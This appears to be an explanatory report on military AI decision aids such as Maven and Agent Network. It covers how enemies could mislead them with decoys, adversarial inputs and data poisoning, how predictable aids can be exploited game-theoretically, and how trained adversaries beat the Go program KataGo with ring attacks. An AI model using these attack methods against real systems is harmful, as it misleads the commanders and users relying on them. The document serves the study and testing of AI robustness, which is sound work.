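# Training Commanders to Outwit and Test Military AI

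## AI decision aids in a headquarters and what it means to defeat one

A military headquarters turns reports from drones, radars, radio intercepts and patrols into orders. The staff receives more than it can read, and has to work out what the enemy is doing and draw up options for the commander. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for part of that work. A decision aid is software that finds, ranks or recommends something for a commander, who keeps the formal decision. It may mark a vehicle in a video, propose which aircraft should attack it, or draft a plan for a brigade.

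An enemy commander may rely on AI decision aids, and officers can then exploit the software's tendencies. Their own headquarters also relies on such software, which will sometimes be wrong, with or without the enemy's help. People speak of "fooling the AI" in both cases, but the phrase covers several different achievements, some of which give no military advantage.

### Maven and Agent Network

The best documented decision aid is the American Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The fullest public account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws partly on unpublished Palantir documentation. It describes a single map-based screen on which users can see what sensors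 have found, compare ways to strike a target, order the strike and watch the result.

Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. These figures come from officials who favour the programme, and they measure volume rather than how many targets were correctly identified. The system is still spreading. The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and NATO has had a version since March 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*).

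Agent Network is newer, and much less about it is public. The Pentagon unveiled it on 25 June 2026, and the trade outlet MeriTalk lists planning, predictive targeting and decision workflows among the network's uses. An agent here is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself, choosing which sources to search and which tools to use. The Department of War promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. It also states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology.

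It is hard to tell how much of Agent Network works yet. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes a phased start, with the first targeting agents to come within the first year. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reported in August that the department had missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Defense One, 2026) cites an intelligence security official from outside the programme who called just keeping track of how every agent is performing a major challenge.

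The US government has also changed its term for AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to the wording of the order quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The Pentagon accordingly renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Both terms will remain in use, because agencies need not revise older documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Some agencies were also still writing "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes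 confusion among federal agencies*. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect beyond human ability, but a "super intelligence" targeting tool in a Pentagon paper from late 2026 is the same sort of software as an "AI" targeting tool in one from that spring.

### One report, four stages

Suppose a brigade is defending a river with a northern and a southern bridge, and keeps a tank battalion in reserve between them. At dawn a drone films a wood on the enemy's bank, opposite the northern bridge. The brigade is invented, but the drone's report takes a path close to the one Maven's users and makers describe.

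The path begins with sensing. The camera records what is in front of it at a given hour, height and light. Other sensors add more data. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven had 179 data sources in 2024 at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. An enemy who knows nothing about software can interfere at this stage by hiding real tanks or parking tank-shaped decoys where the drone will pass.

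Next, software labels what the sensors recorded and combines it into one picture. Maven's computer-vision models, trained on millions of labelled images, put a yellow box round a possible target, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts can check the labels. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then help interpret the results. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that these models can absorb thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. In the invented case, the software labels eight shapes as tanks and matches them with radio traffic from the same area, so the map now shows a tank company in the northern wood.

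Labels go wrong for different reasons. An unfamiliar input is unlike the data the system trained on, whether or not anyone intended it to be, such as a tank under a home-made cage of steel mesh. An adversarial input is designed to make the model give a wrong output. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from or draws its picture from, such as by planting false entries in a database of enemy units. Combining data spreads the error, whatever its cause. *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026) describes the US Army's Next-Generation Command and Control, in which every level of command reads from one shared data layer. This saves a great deal of time, but presumably also lets a wrong label reach the division and the gun battery at the same time.

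The aid now makes a recommendation. In Maven this can be a ranked list of aircraft or guns for a given target, with the time to strike, distance and fuel needed, or a course of action, meaning a candidate plan that states who does what, where and when. Staffs have long produced these plans by hand. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Army's seven-step planning process, four steps of which are developing courses of action, wargaming them, comparing them and approving one. The paper also explains that this stage is hard for software because a staff has incomplete and sometimes deceptive information, whereas the whole board is visible in chess and Go. A program therefore cannot easily calculate the risk and reward of a move. The brigade's aid works from the map, takes the tank company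 as given, and recommends sending the reserve battalion north by noon.

The last step is human acceptance. The brigade commander can approve the recommendation, change it, reject it or ask for another look at the wood. Officials and contractors put great weight on this step. Palantir, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), maintains that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. But the time for this step is shrinking. At an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, where operators questioned Maven in plain English through Anthropic's language model Claude, an officer told CBS News, in *AI warfare is here* (2026), that a decision which might have taken two or three hours five years earlier took three minutes. A person approved that target, but three minutes limits how much a person can check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept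 a machine's advice without enough checking, also makes the approval less of a safeguard than it seems.

The division into four follows Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which splits automated work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A decision aid by definition leaves the choice to a person, so the commander's acceptance replaces the last step. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, describes its own system in much the same way in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), where he speaks of a "golden thread" that connects sensor data, aggregation, visualisation and decision-making. Agents make the stages somewhat harder to separate, because an agent that decides which sources to query already shapes what information the headquarters receives, and may also write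 the recommendation.

### Three levels of success

The eight tanks in the wood are inflatable decoys, and the real attack will come over the southern bridge. The software has labelled the decoys wrongly, and its recommendation is also wrong. But the commander's engineers told her the evening before that the northern bridge can no longer carry a tank. Any tanks in the wood could not cross, so she leaves the reserve where it is. The reserve meets the attack in the south, as it would have done without the decoys.

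The enemy has succeeded completely against the software and gained nothing from it. So it helps to keep three levels apart:

- The output is wrong: the aid gives a label, ranking or recommendation that does not fit the facts.
- The decision is wrong: the commander chooses something that she would not have chosen had she known the facts.
- The outcome changes: the fight goes differently from how it would have gone without the deception.

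A small change to the story shows how the last two differ. If the engineers' message never arrives and she sends the battalion north, her decision is wrong. But if a fuel shortage delays the southern attack by a day, the battalion has time to drive back and the outcome is the same. The outcome changes only if the attack comes while the battalion is away and succeeds because of that.

Military deception planners had reached this view before the present aids existed. The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Deception* (2024) describes deception as a sequence of see, think, do, and tells planners to work backwards from the "do". The target is the enemy decision-maker with the authority to order the desired action. Enemy sensors and intelligence staffs normally only pass the story to that person. The plan must also change what the target does, not just what the target believes. In one of the manual's examples,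 the aim is to keep an armoured reserve out of the way until 36 hours after the operation begins. Success then depends on how much this contributed to the mission, since the troops and equipment used for deception could have been used directly in the fight. By that standard, a fooled image classifier has only passed the story along, and the brigade's enemy gained nothing from its eight decoys.

The levels do not always follow in order, because a commander can make a wrong decision even when the AI's output is right. The same manual allows for deception that makes the target less certain by presenting several plausible versions of events. If an enemy shows decoys every morning for a week, the commander may learn to ignore the map and disregard a correct warning on the eighth morning.

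Claims about outputs, decisions and outcomes also call for different evidence. To show that an output is wrong, a researcher needs the software and the correct answer, and can run thousands of cases on a computer. Testing a claim about decisions requires officers to make them, some with the deception and some without, because there is no other way to know what they would have chosen without it. Testing a claim about outcomes requires fighting the battle, or a good imitation of it, more than once. Published results probably concentrate on outputs because they are the easiest to test, but a high success rate there is weak evidence about decisions and outcomes. It is stronger evidence about decisions if the commander's staff approve nearly everything within minutes, because a wrong output is then likely to lead to a wrong decision.

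### Outwitting, testing and overruling

The January 2026 Pentagon AI strategy includes finding new ways to fight both with and against AI-enabled capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Preparing officers for that involves three different tasks. People confuse them, probably because all three draw on the same knowledge of how the software fails.

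An officer trying to outwit an enemy's aid cannot open the software and has to infer how it behaves from what the enemy does. The key property is the aid's predictability, which is how well an outsider can forecast its output from what the outsider knows. Three terms from game theory are useful here. A best response is the choice that does best against a given opponent's behaviour. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more an opponent gains from a best response to it than from equilibrium play. The military term counter-AI is broader than outwitting and covers any measure intended to make an enemy's AI fail or mislead its users. The enemy's decision and the outcome show whether the officer has outwitted the aid.

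People who test their own side's aid work from inside, usually with access to the software and time to repeat a trial. They produce evidence about how the system behaves in general, for whoever must decide whether to field it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, separate the AI model from the agent (the model plus its memory and tools) and from the deployed system, which includes other agents, the operators and their organisation. A good result for the model does not automatically carry over to the deployed system. Results also go out of date, because an agent that retains memory changes after testing even if nobody updates it. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues conclude that the record supports narrow claims about such systems, within stated limits, but not broad ones.

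A commander deciding whether to overrule her own aid must judge a single recommendation without knowing the true answer. A test may have shown that the labelling software is wrong about one vehicle in fifty. That is useful to know, but the brigade commander cannot tell from it whether the software has mislabelled a vehicle in the wood. She needs an independent reason for doubt, such as her engineers' message, because rejecting good advice can also lose battles. Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight, but they do not assess how well operators supervise these systems, because that would require studying people as well as software.

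Skill at one of these jobs may not carry over to another. A decoy that fools the brigade's own labelling software might fail against an enemy who uses different sensors and training data. An officer who is good at fooling software in exercises has practised creating a false picture, but may still miss one on her own screen.

### What "red team" means

The same mix-up runs through the term "red team", which soldiers use for three groups of people.

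One group is the critics on the commander's own staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* summarises a 2016 note from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff that recommends having independent experts challenge assumptions and counter groupthink while a plan is being made. These experts critique the plan and may argue as devil's advocates. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, wants them in US Army units down to the battalion and finds few there. The Army's main planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages, and in 2021 the Army cut funding for the school that taught it. Oren's evidence is doctrine, interviews and history, so how much these critics improve plans remains largely a matter of professional judgement.

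Other red teams play the enemy. Marine Corps University's *5-33 Red Cell* describes a group under the intelligence staff that acts as a "thinking" enemy, reacting to planners' moves as they wargame a course of action. In a larger exercise, a whole unit may play the enemy with real vehicles and radios. Such a unit is an opposing force, a term worth using because it avoids the ambiguity of "red team".

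The remaining group attacks systems. Armed Forces Journal's *Don’t box in the red team* (2012) noted that some red teams specialised in physical intrusion and others in emulation, and that cyber work was bringing new challenges. An AI red team belongs to this technical tradition, as its members look for failures in an AI system by acting as its adversary.

A general who hears that "the red team has been over" the brigade's new decision aid should ask which red team. It may have been staff critics who questioned the plan the aid produced, or an opposing force that beat the brigade while the aid was running, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the aid. Either group could have done its work without trying to make the software fail.

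## Why a predictable decision aid can be exploited

The brigade's enemy built eight decoys to mislead the labelling software. If the enemy could predict where the brigade will put its reserve, it would not need them, because it could attack at the other bridge. Game theory offers a way to calculate how much the enemy would gain from that prediction. Much of the research on using such predictions, and on the danger of trusting them, comes from people who write poker programs.

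### The reserve game

Reduce the brigade's problem to one choice. Each night the decision aid recommends placing the reserve behind the northern or the southern bridge, and the commander accepts. The attacker picks a bridge without seeing where the reserve went that night. With invented figures, the attacker's chance of success is:

| | Reserve in the North | Reserve in the South |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the North | 0.2 | 0.8 |
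| Attack in the South | 0.6 | 0.2 |

This is a zero-sum game, because whatever one side gains the other loses. The attacker's best response is to attack wherever the reserve is not. If the reserve is in the North, for example, an attack in the South succeeds 60% of the time, while an attack in the North succeeds only 20% of the time. But the defender would then want to move the reserve to meet the attack, and the attacker would want to change bridges again, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, each side uses a mixed strategy, which means it chooses at random with set probabilities.

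If the reserve is in the North with probability q, an attack in the North succeeds with probability 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q, and an attack in the South succeeds with probability 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.4q. The attacker will choose the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender does best to make the two probabilities equal. Both are 0.44 when q = 0.6. By the same calculation, the attacker does best to attack in the North 40% of the time and in the South 60%. This mix succeeds 44% of the time wherever the reserve is, and this 44% is the value of the game.

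*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a strategy's exploitability in a zero-sum game as the gap between the game's value, here 0.44, and the strategy's worst-case payoff. An aid that always recommends North lets a best-responding attacker succeed 60% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16. If it recommends North 80% of the time, the attacker succeeds 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 52%, of the time, and exploitability falls to 0.08. An aid that tosses a coin recommends North too rarely, so an attack there succeeds half the time, for an exploitability of 0.06. Recommending North 60% of the time has an exploitability of zero, even if the attacker knows that percentage, as long as the defender hides tonight's placement.

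"Always North" is a defensible rule. In *Military Decision and Game Theory*, Haywood (1954) described US doctrine as telling a commander to choose the course of action that promises the most success given what the enemy is capable of doing, an approach he called conservative. A defender who has to pick one placement on that basis will put the reserve in the North, because the attacker then succeeds at most 60% of the time, compared with up to 80% if the reserve is in the South. A careful staff would reach the same answer every night, and so would software built to imitate one. An enemy who has watched for a week, or who works through the same table, will attack in the South.

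### A good record can hide the weakness

The brigade might not notice the problem. If the attacker plays its own equilibrium mix, it succeeds 44% of the time against "always North", the same rate as against the perfect mix. *DeepStack* (2017), which introduced a strong poker program, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who almost always chooses rock will break even, on average, against one who chooses at random, but anyone who notices the habit can win by choosing paper.

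Leading poker programs had severe weaknesses of this kind. In the 2016 computer poker championship, the best three programs beat one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a forced opening bet). Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, then tested several leading programs, including two of those three, against a specialised opponent. It could query their strategies but looked only one action ahead. It still won several big blinds per hand, far more than the 0.75 a player loses by folding every hand. The programs had looked strong because their usual opponents were not looking for their mistakes, and the same later proved true of strong Go programs.

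Lisý and Bowling's figures are lower bounds, because a cleverer opponent might have won more. In large games nobody can compute an exact best response, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trains an opponent to find a good response by trial and error. A real headquarters faces far more possibilities than a card game offers, and if a trained opponent fails to beat an aid, that is only modest evidence that no opponent could.

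### What five nights of watching reveal

Suppose the attacker thinks the aid is equally likely to follow "always North" or the 60% mix. The first rule makes a northern placement certain, and the second gives it a probability of 0.6. Each northern placement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "always North" by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the attacker sees tanks placed in the north on five mornings in a row, the odds rise to 1.67 to the fifth power, or about 13 to 1, without the attacker seeing any code. This is a probability of 93%.

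The starting odds matter a good deal. An attacker who initially gave "always North" one chance in ten would be only 59% sure of it after the same five nights. A milder bias also takes much longer to find. An attacker would need roughly 28 nights to distinguish an aid that chooses North 80% of the time from the 60% mix with the same 13-to-1 confidence, if the placements come out in the expected proportions. The attacker's reward for finding this bias is also half as large.

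Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, show that mild biases are hard to exploit. In a six-card version of poker, they used 12 simulated opponents that strayed slightly from equilibrium at many points instead of making one glaring mistake. A cautious method that waited for proof in its winnings before acting never acted against any of them over the main test length. A bolder method that played a best response to what it had learned so far ended 0.66 chips per hand below the equilibrium result against one of them.

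The results are similar for human players. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, tested whether 500 people played randomly over 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, based on how often they made each choice and whether successive choices were independent. The test detected departures from random play in 195 of them. The other 305 may have randomised well, or 50 rounds may have been too few to detect their patterns.

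The attacker also sees only where the reserve went, not what the aid recommended or why the commander agreed. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) analyses this problem in a small card game where one player sees the other's bets but never the other's cards. A big bet could come from a player with a king or from one bluffing with a jack, so the observer does not know whether to update its estimate of how the player bets with kings or with jacks. Similarly, five northern placements of the reserve might come from a fixed rule, or from a report that the southern bridge was closed all week, in which case the pattern ends when the bridge reopens. More observation does not necessarily help, because *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods can fail to converge on an opponent's true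 strategy even if that strategy never changes and the number of observations is unlimited.

### Bait

Under either of the two rules compared above, an attack in the South is at least as likely to succeed as one in the North. It succeeds 60% of the time if the aid always chooses North, and 44% of the time, the same as an attack in the North, if the aid follows the equilibrium mix. But the attacker left out the possibility that the defender showed the reserve in the North for five days to draw an attack in the South, and will move it there on the sixth night. In that case, the attacker's chance of success drops to 20%.

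Compared with the 44% that the attacker can guarantee itself, going South gains it 16 percentage points if the reserve is in the North and loses it 24 if not. If q is the probability that the reserve is in the North tonight, going South is better only if 0.2 + 0.4q is more than 0.44, which means q must be more than 60%. Five past placements are evidence of that only to the extent that the attacker can rule out a trap. *StratFormer* (2026) notes more generally that a best response can itself become highly exploitable if the opponent model behind it is wrong.

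Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker strategy of starting out very conservatively and turning aggressive once the opponent begins to take advantage. The false pattern costs the player money on every hand. A brigade may lose almost nothing by setting a false pattern, because the location of its reserve matters little on a night without an attack. Bait should therefore require the least sacrifice where attacks are rare, and the attacker also has the fewest chances to test its theory there.

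A decision aid that adapts to the enemy's habits gives the enemy a reason to fake some of them. Research on guarding targets such as ports treats deception as an ordinary option for either side. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who feeds misleading attack data to a defender that learns from it. *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?* (Nguyen and Xu, 2022) studies a defender who misleads attackers about how heavily it patrols.

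An attacker can hedge by going South 80% of the time instead of always. It then succeeds 52% of the time against "always North" and 32% of the time if the reserve is waiting in the South. This halves both the extra gain and the extra risk. Larger games can allow a better trade-off. Against one strongly biased opponent, Li and Huang's hedged strategy kept 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability of the full best response. Their method also calculates each new strategy's worst-case loss before playing it and discards the strategy if that loss exceeds a preset limit. This protects a player who has misjudged the opponent, but it requires knowing the whole game.

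### What exploitation requires, and what war changes

To exploit a pattern, an attacker needs enough observations to identify the rule behind it and enough time to act before the rule changes. Poker programs can play thousands of hands against the same opponent under the same rules. But a brigade places its reserve once a night, and within a week the front may have moved or a software update may have changed the aid. Moving a force to the southern bridge also takes time, and the defender may see it.

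An opponent may also drop a pattern once someone exploits it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) considers opponents that keep learning from one game to the next, so a player can test a strategy only by revealing it to them. A strategy's past wins can then overstate its chance of winning again. After the first successful attack in the South, the reserve will probably be there to meet the next one.

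The table of probabilities is itself doubtful. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, a US Army monograph, argues that solving such a game is easy but reducing a complex situation to a table of payoffs is hard, and Army doctrine had no method for doing so. Cantwell proposed a ten-step method, but it still depends on the decision-maker's understanding of the situation. A staff could easily estimate that an attack in the South against a northern reserve succeeds 60% of the time when the true figure is 40%. At 40%, the equilibrium has the reserve in the North 75% of the time, the value of the game falls to 35%, and the attacker's gain from knowing "always North" shrinks from 16 points to 5.

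The model also assumes that the two sides want exactly opposite things, that both are rational, and that each chooses without seeing the other's choice. In practice, both commanders may prefer a quiet night, and a reserve in the wrong place may have time to drive back. Each side may also know more than outsiders think. Haywood had analysed two battle decisions of the Second World War. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, recounts how facts revealed long afterwards changed how the historical case was understood and were relevant to the core of Haywood's paper. The reserve game is more useful for identifying which facts an attacker would need than for calculating the odds of a real attack.

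### Why a language model's variety is not a mixed strategy

Aids built on language models can answer the same question differently each time, but this does not by itself protect them from exploitation. A model writes by drawing each word or piece of a word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. This random wording does not give the aid's choices the particular probabilities that an equilibrium mix needs, which depend on what the enemy stands to gain. Nor does it ensure, as an equilibrium mix also requires, that the enemy cannot forecast those choices from anything it can see, including earlier choices.

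Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a game with the same structure as the reserve game, in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. Foster then raised the matching player's prize for one of its two options. In equilibrium that player still chooses each option half the time, because its mix must make both options equally good for the opponent, whose prizes have not changed. At the highest prize, the models that reasoned before answering chose the option with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7% of replies. Human subjects in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time, so people make the same error. A military aid that made this error would keep the reserve at whichever bridge its own side values most.

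Foster read 48 samples of reasoning from three models, and in every one the model worked out an equilibrium mix and then argued for a single option. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had found much the same in a task with no opponent. Models asked to answer "1" 49% of the time and "0" otherwise nearly always answered "0". Setting one model's temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference. In Foster's game, higher temperatures added some variety, but they pushed choices towards an even split whatever the equilibrium was. For the brigade, an even split would let the attacker succeed 50% of the time.

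An aid can choose each option in the right overall proportion and still be predictable. With equal prizes, one of Foster's models chose whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each option first half the time, so the model chose each one 50% of the time even though every choice was predictable. If the brigade's aid recommended whichever bridge the evening report mentioned first, and that was the northern one on 60% of nights, its record would match the equilibrium. But an enemy who could predict the order of the report would succeed 60% of the time when the aid chose the northern bridge and 80% when it chose the southern one, or 68% overall, which is worse for the brigade than "always North". Showing models their own past choices did not make them unpredictable either. When asked for an even split, five of the six came close to it by switching options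 80 to 99% of the time, so an opponent could usually predict each choice from the one before.

A separate source of random numbers helped much more. With one available, all six models followed a stated mix closely, though in the game some did not use it when the big prize was at stake. Without the random numbers, an opponent fitted to a model's choices earned 16 to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. With them, the gain was 4 to 14% against four models and indistinguishable from zero against the other two. These percentages do not carry over to a headquarters, because the models were playing one-off games for imaginary dollars and none was its maker's strongest. Stronger models may do better, but *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that even strong ones stopped randomising against weaker opponents and tried to exploit their patterns instead. An opponent could bait an aid that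 does this by showing it a false pattern.

If several brigades use the same model with similar instructions, an enemy may also have more observations to work with, because it might learn from all of them at once. Foster compared separate copies of the same model answering the same prompt. In the role with the growing prize and without random numbers, reasoning copies agreed at least 83% of the time in all but one case. But Foster leaves open whether the models' biases persist from one setting to another.

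### The predictability that users want

Armed forces have good reasons to want predictable software. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, writes that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, treat it as a risk when people cannot predict what an AI system will do. But an enemy would also like to predict what the system will do.

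Training that makes a model more dependable may also make it more predictable. Yang and Zhang suspect that their models' rigid answers come partly from training on problems with one correct solution, which developers also use to make models dependable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that models were better at randomness before the later training that makes them useful assistants.

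The conflict is limited to choices that the enemy would like to anticipate, such as where the reserve goes, because variation is useful only there. Software that labels a tank should give the same label every time, since misidentifying vehicles at random would not hinder the enemy. Even for choices that should vary, the staff can know the full rule. They can confirm over many nights that the aid chooses North 60% of the time, and the enemy gains nothing from knowing this too, as long as each night's draw stays secret.

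The staff can no longer judge a single recommendation by whether it looks normal. Under the equilibrium mix, the aid sends the reserve South on 40% of nights, and a commander who sees "South" on her screen cannot tell from that alone whether it came from the draw or from a fault. She will naturally want to overrule recommendations that look odd. If she accepts every "North" and rejects half of the "Souths", the reserve is in the North 80% of the time, and the attacker's chance rises back to 52%.

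## Strong game-playing systems beaten by weaker opponents

Researchers have built a program for the board game Go that loses to beginners but beats one of the strongest Go programs almost every time. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and the gap between the best programs and the best human players has widened since, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

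### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a free-to-download program that learned Go by playing against itself. KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches possible continuations. This search is usually measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version played better than any human once it had more than 128 visits per move.

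The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It began with random moves and played against a frozen copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to enter any position into the network and read its output, but not access to its internal values. The adversary could make only legal moves. Because a beginner would lose every game against the full program, the researchers started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

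A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained a second adversary against the patched version, and after about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on, it had found a different weakness. Its training still took 14% as much computing as KataGo's own, because each game against a deeply searching opponent requires a lot of computation.

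This second adversary also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five.

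### A ring of stones

The adversary exploits KataGo's weakness with groups of stones that form a ring. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones by capturing the small group inside, but it usually plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

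Nobody has fully explained the mistake. KataGo's developer suggested that the network learned to judge whether a group is safe from local features, which fail on a long loop. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect the self-play training, because a program that only plays its equal may never have to learn about such rings. Either way, the position is legal and easy for a person to read, but unfamiliar to KataGo. It is also an adversarial input when somebody sets it up on purpose.

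The adversary is otherwise bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It also played over 2,300 online games against the public and earned a rank typical of beginners. Its training had rewarded only what works against KataGo, and most people capture the small group. Amateurs can therefore beat an adversary that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals.

### A person learns the trick

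Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. Pelrine also won after giving that program three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A professional with nine extra stones would beat almost anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other top programs, including FineArt, made by the Chinese company Tencent.

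The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it kept predicting their replies as if they were KataGo. Pelrine understood the idea well enough to adapt it to a new opponent, and beat Leela Zero too, at a setting of 100,000 visits. But it was a program that discovered the idea. Players had studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness before the program found it.

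### Three attempts at a cure

A ring attack is easy to describe, and novices can learn to stop it. Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of teaching a program that plays far better than any human to stop it too, and judged each one by training a new attacker against the resulting program.

KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest fix. From December 2022, they started a small share of KataGo's practice games from hand-built positions in which a ring attack was under way. This worked well against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version limited to 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the new versions, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues got similar results against later versions that had received much more of the special training. One of their attackers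 also used a new attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot make the recapture it predicted. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more deeply.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it could beat that attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch to about the level of a top professional.

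| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 version | 4,096 | 75% |
| | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every attacker in the table used some kind of ring. The attacker that beat the nine-round program was the last in the series, and the program had not played it before. The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had not played any of the intermediate versions. Using less than 5% of the defended program's computing, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

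The defences meant that attacks took more computing and were sometimes less reliable. Blocking any one known attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But the programs did not learn the general idea of a ring. A slightly different shape inside the loop, which makes no difference to a human defender, was enough to beat them again.

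Pelrine's attempts to copy the new attacks give a rough idea of how much harder they had become to carry out. One attack worked on the third try, against the December 2023 version with 4,096 visits. Another took more than 20 tries, even though the program had only 512 visits. Pelrine never got the two-stone trick to work at 256 visits or more.

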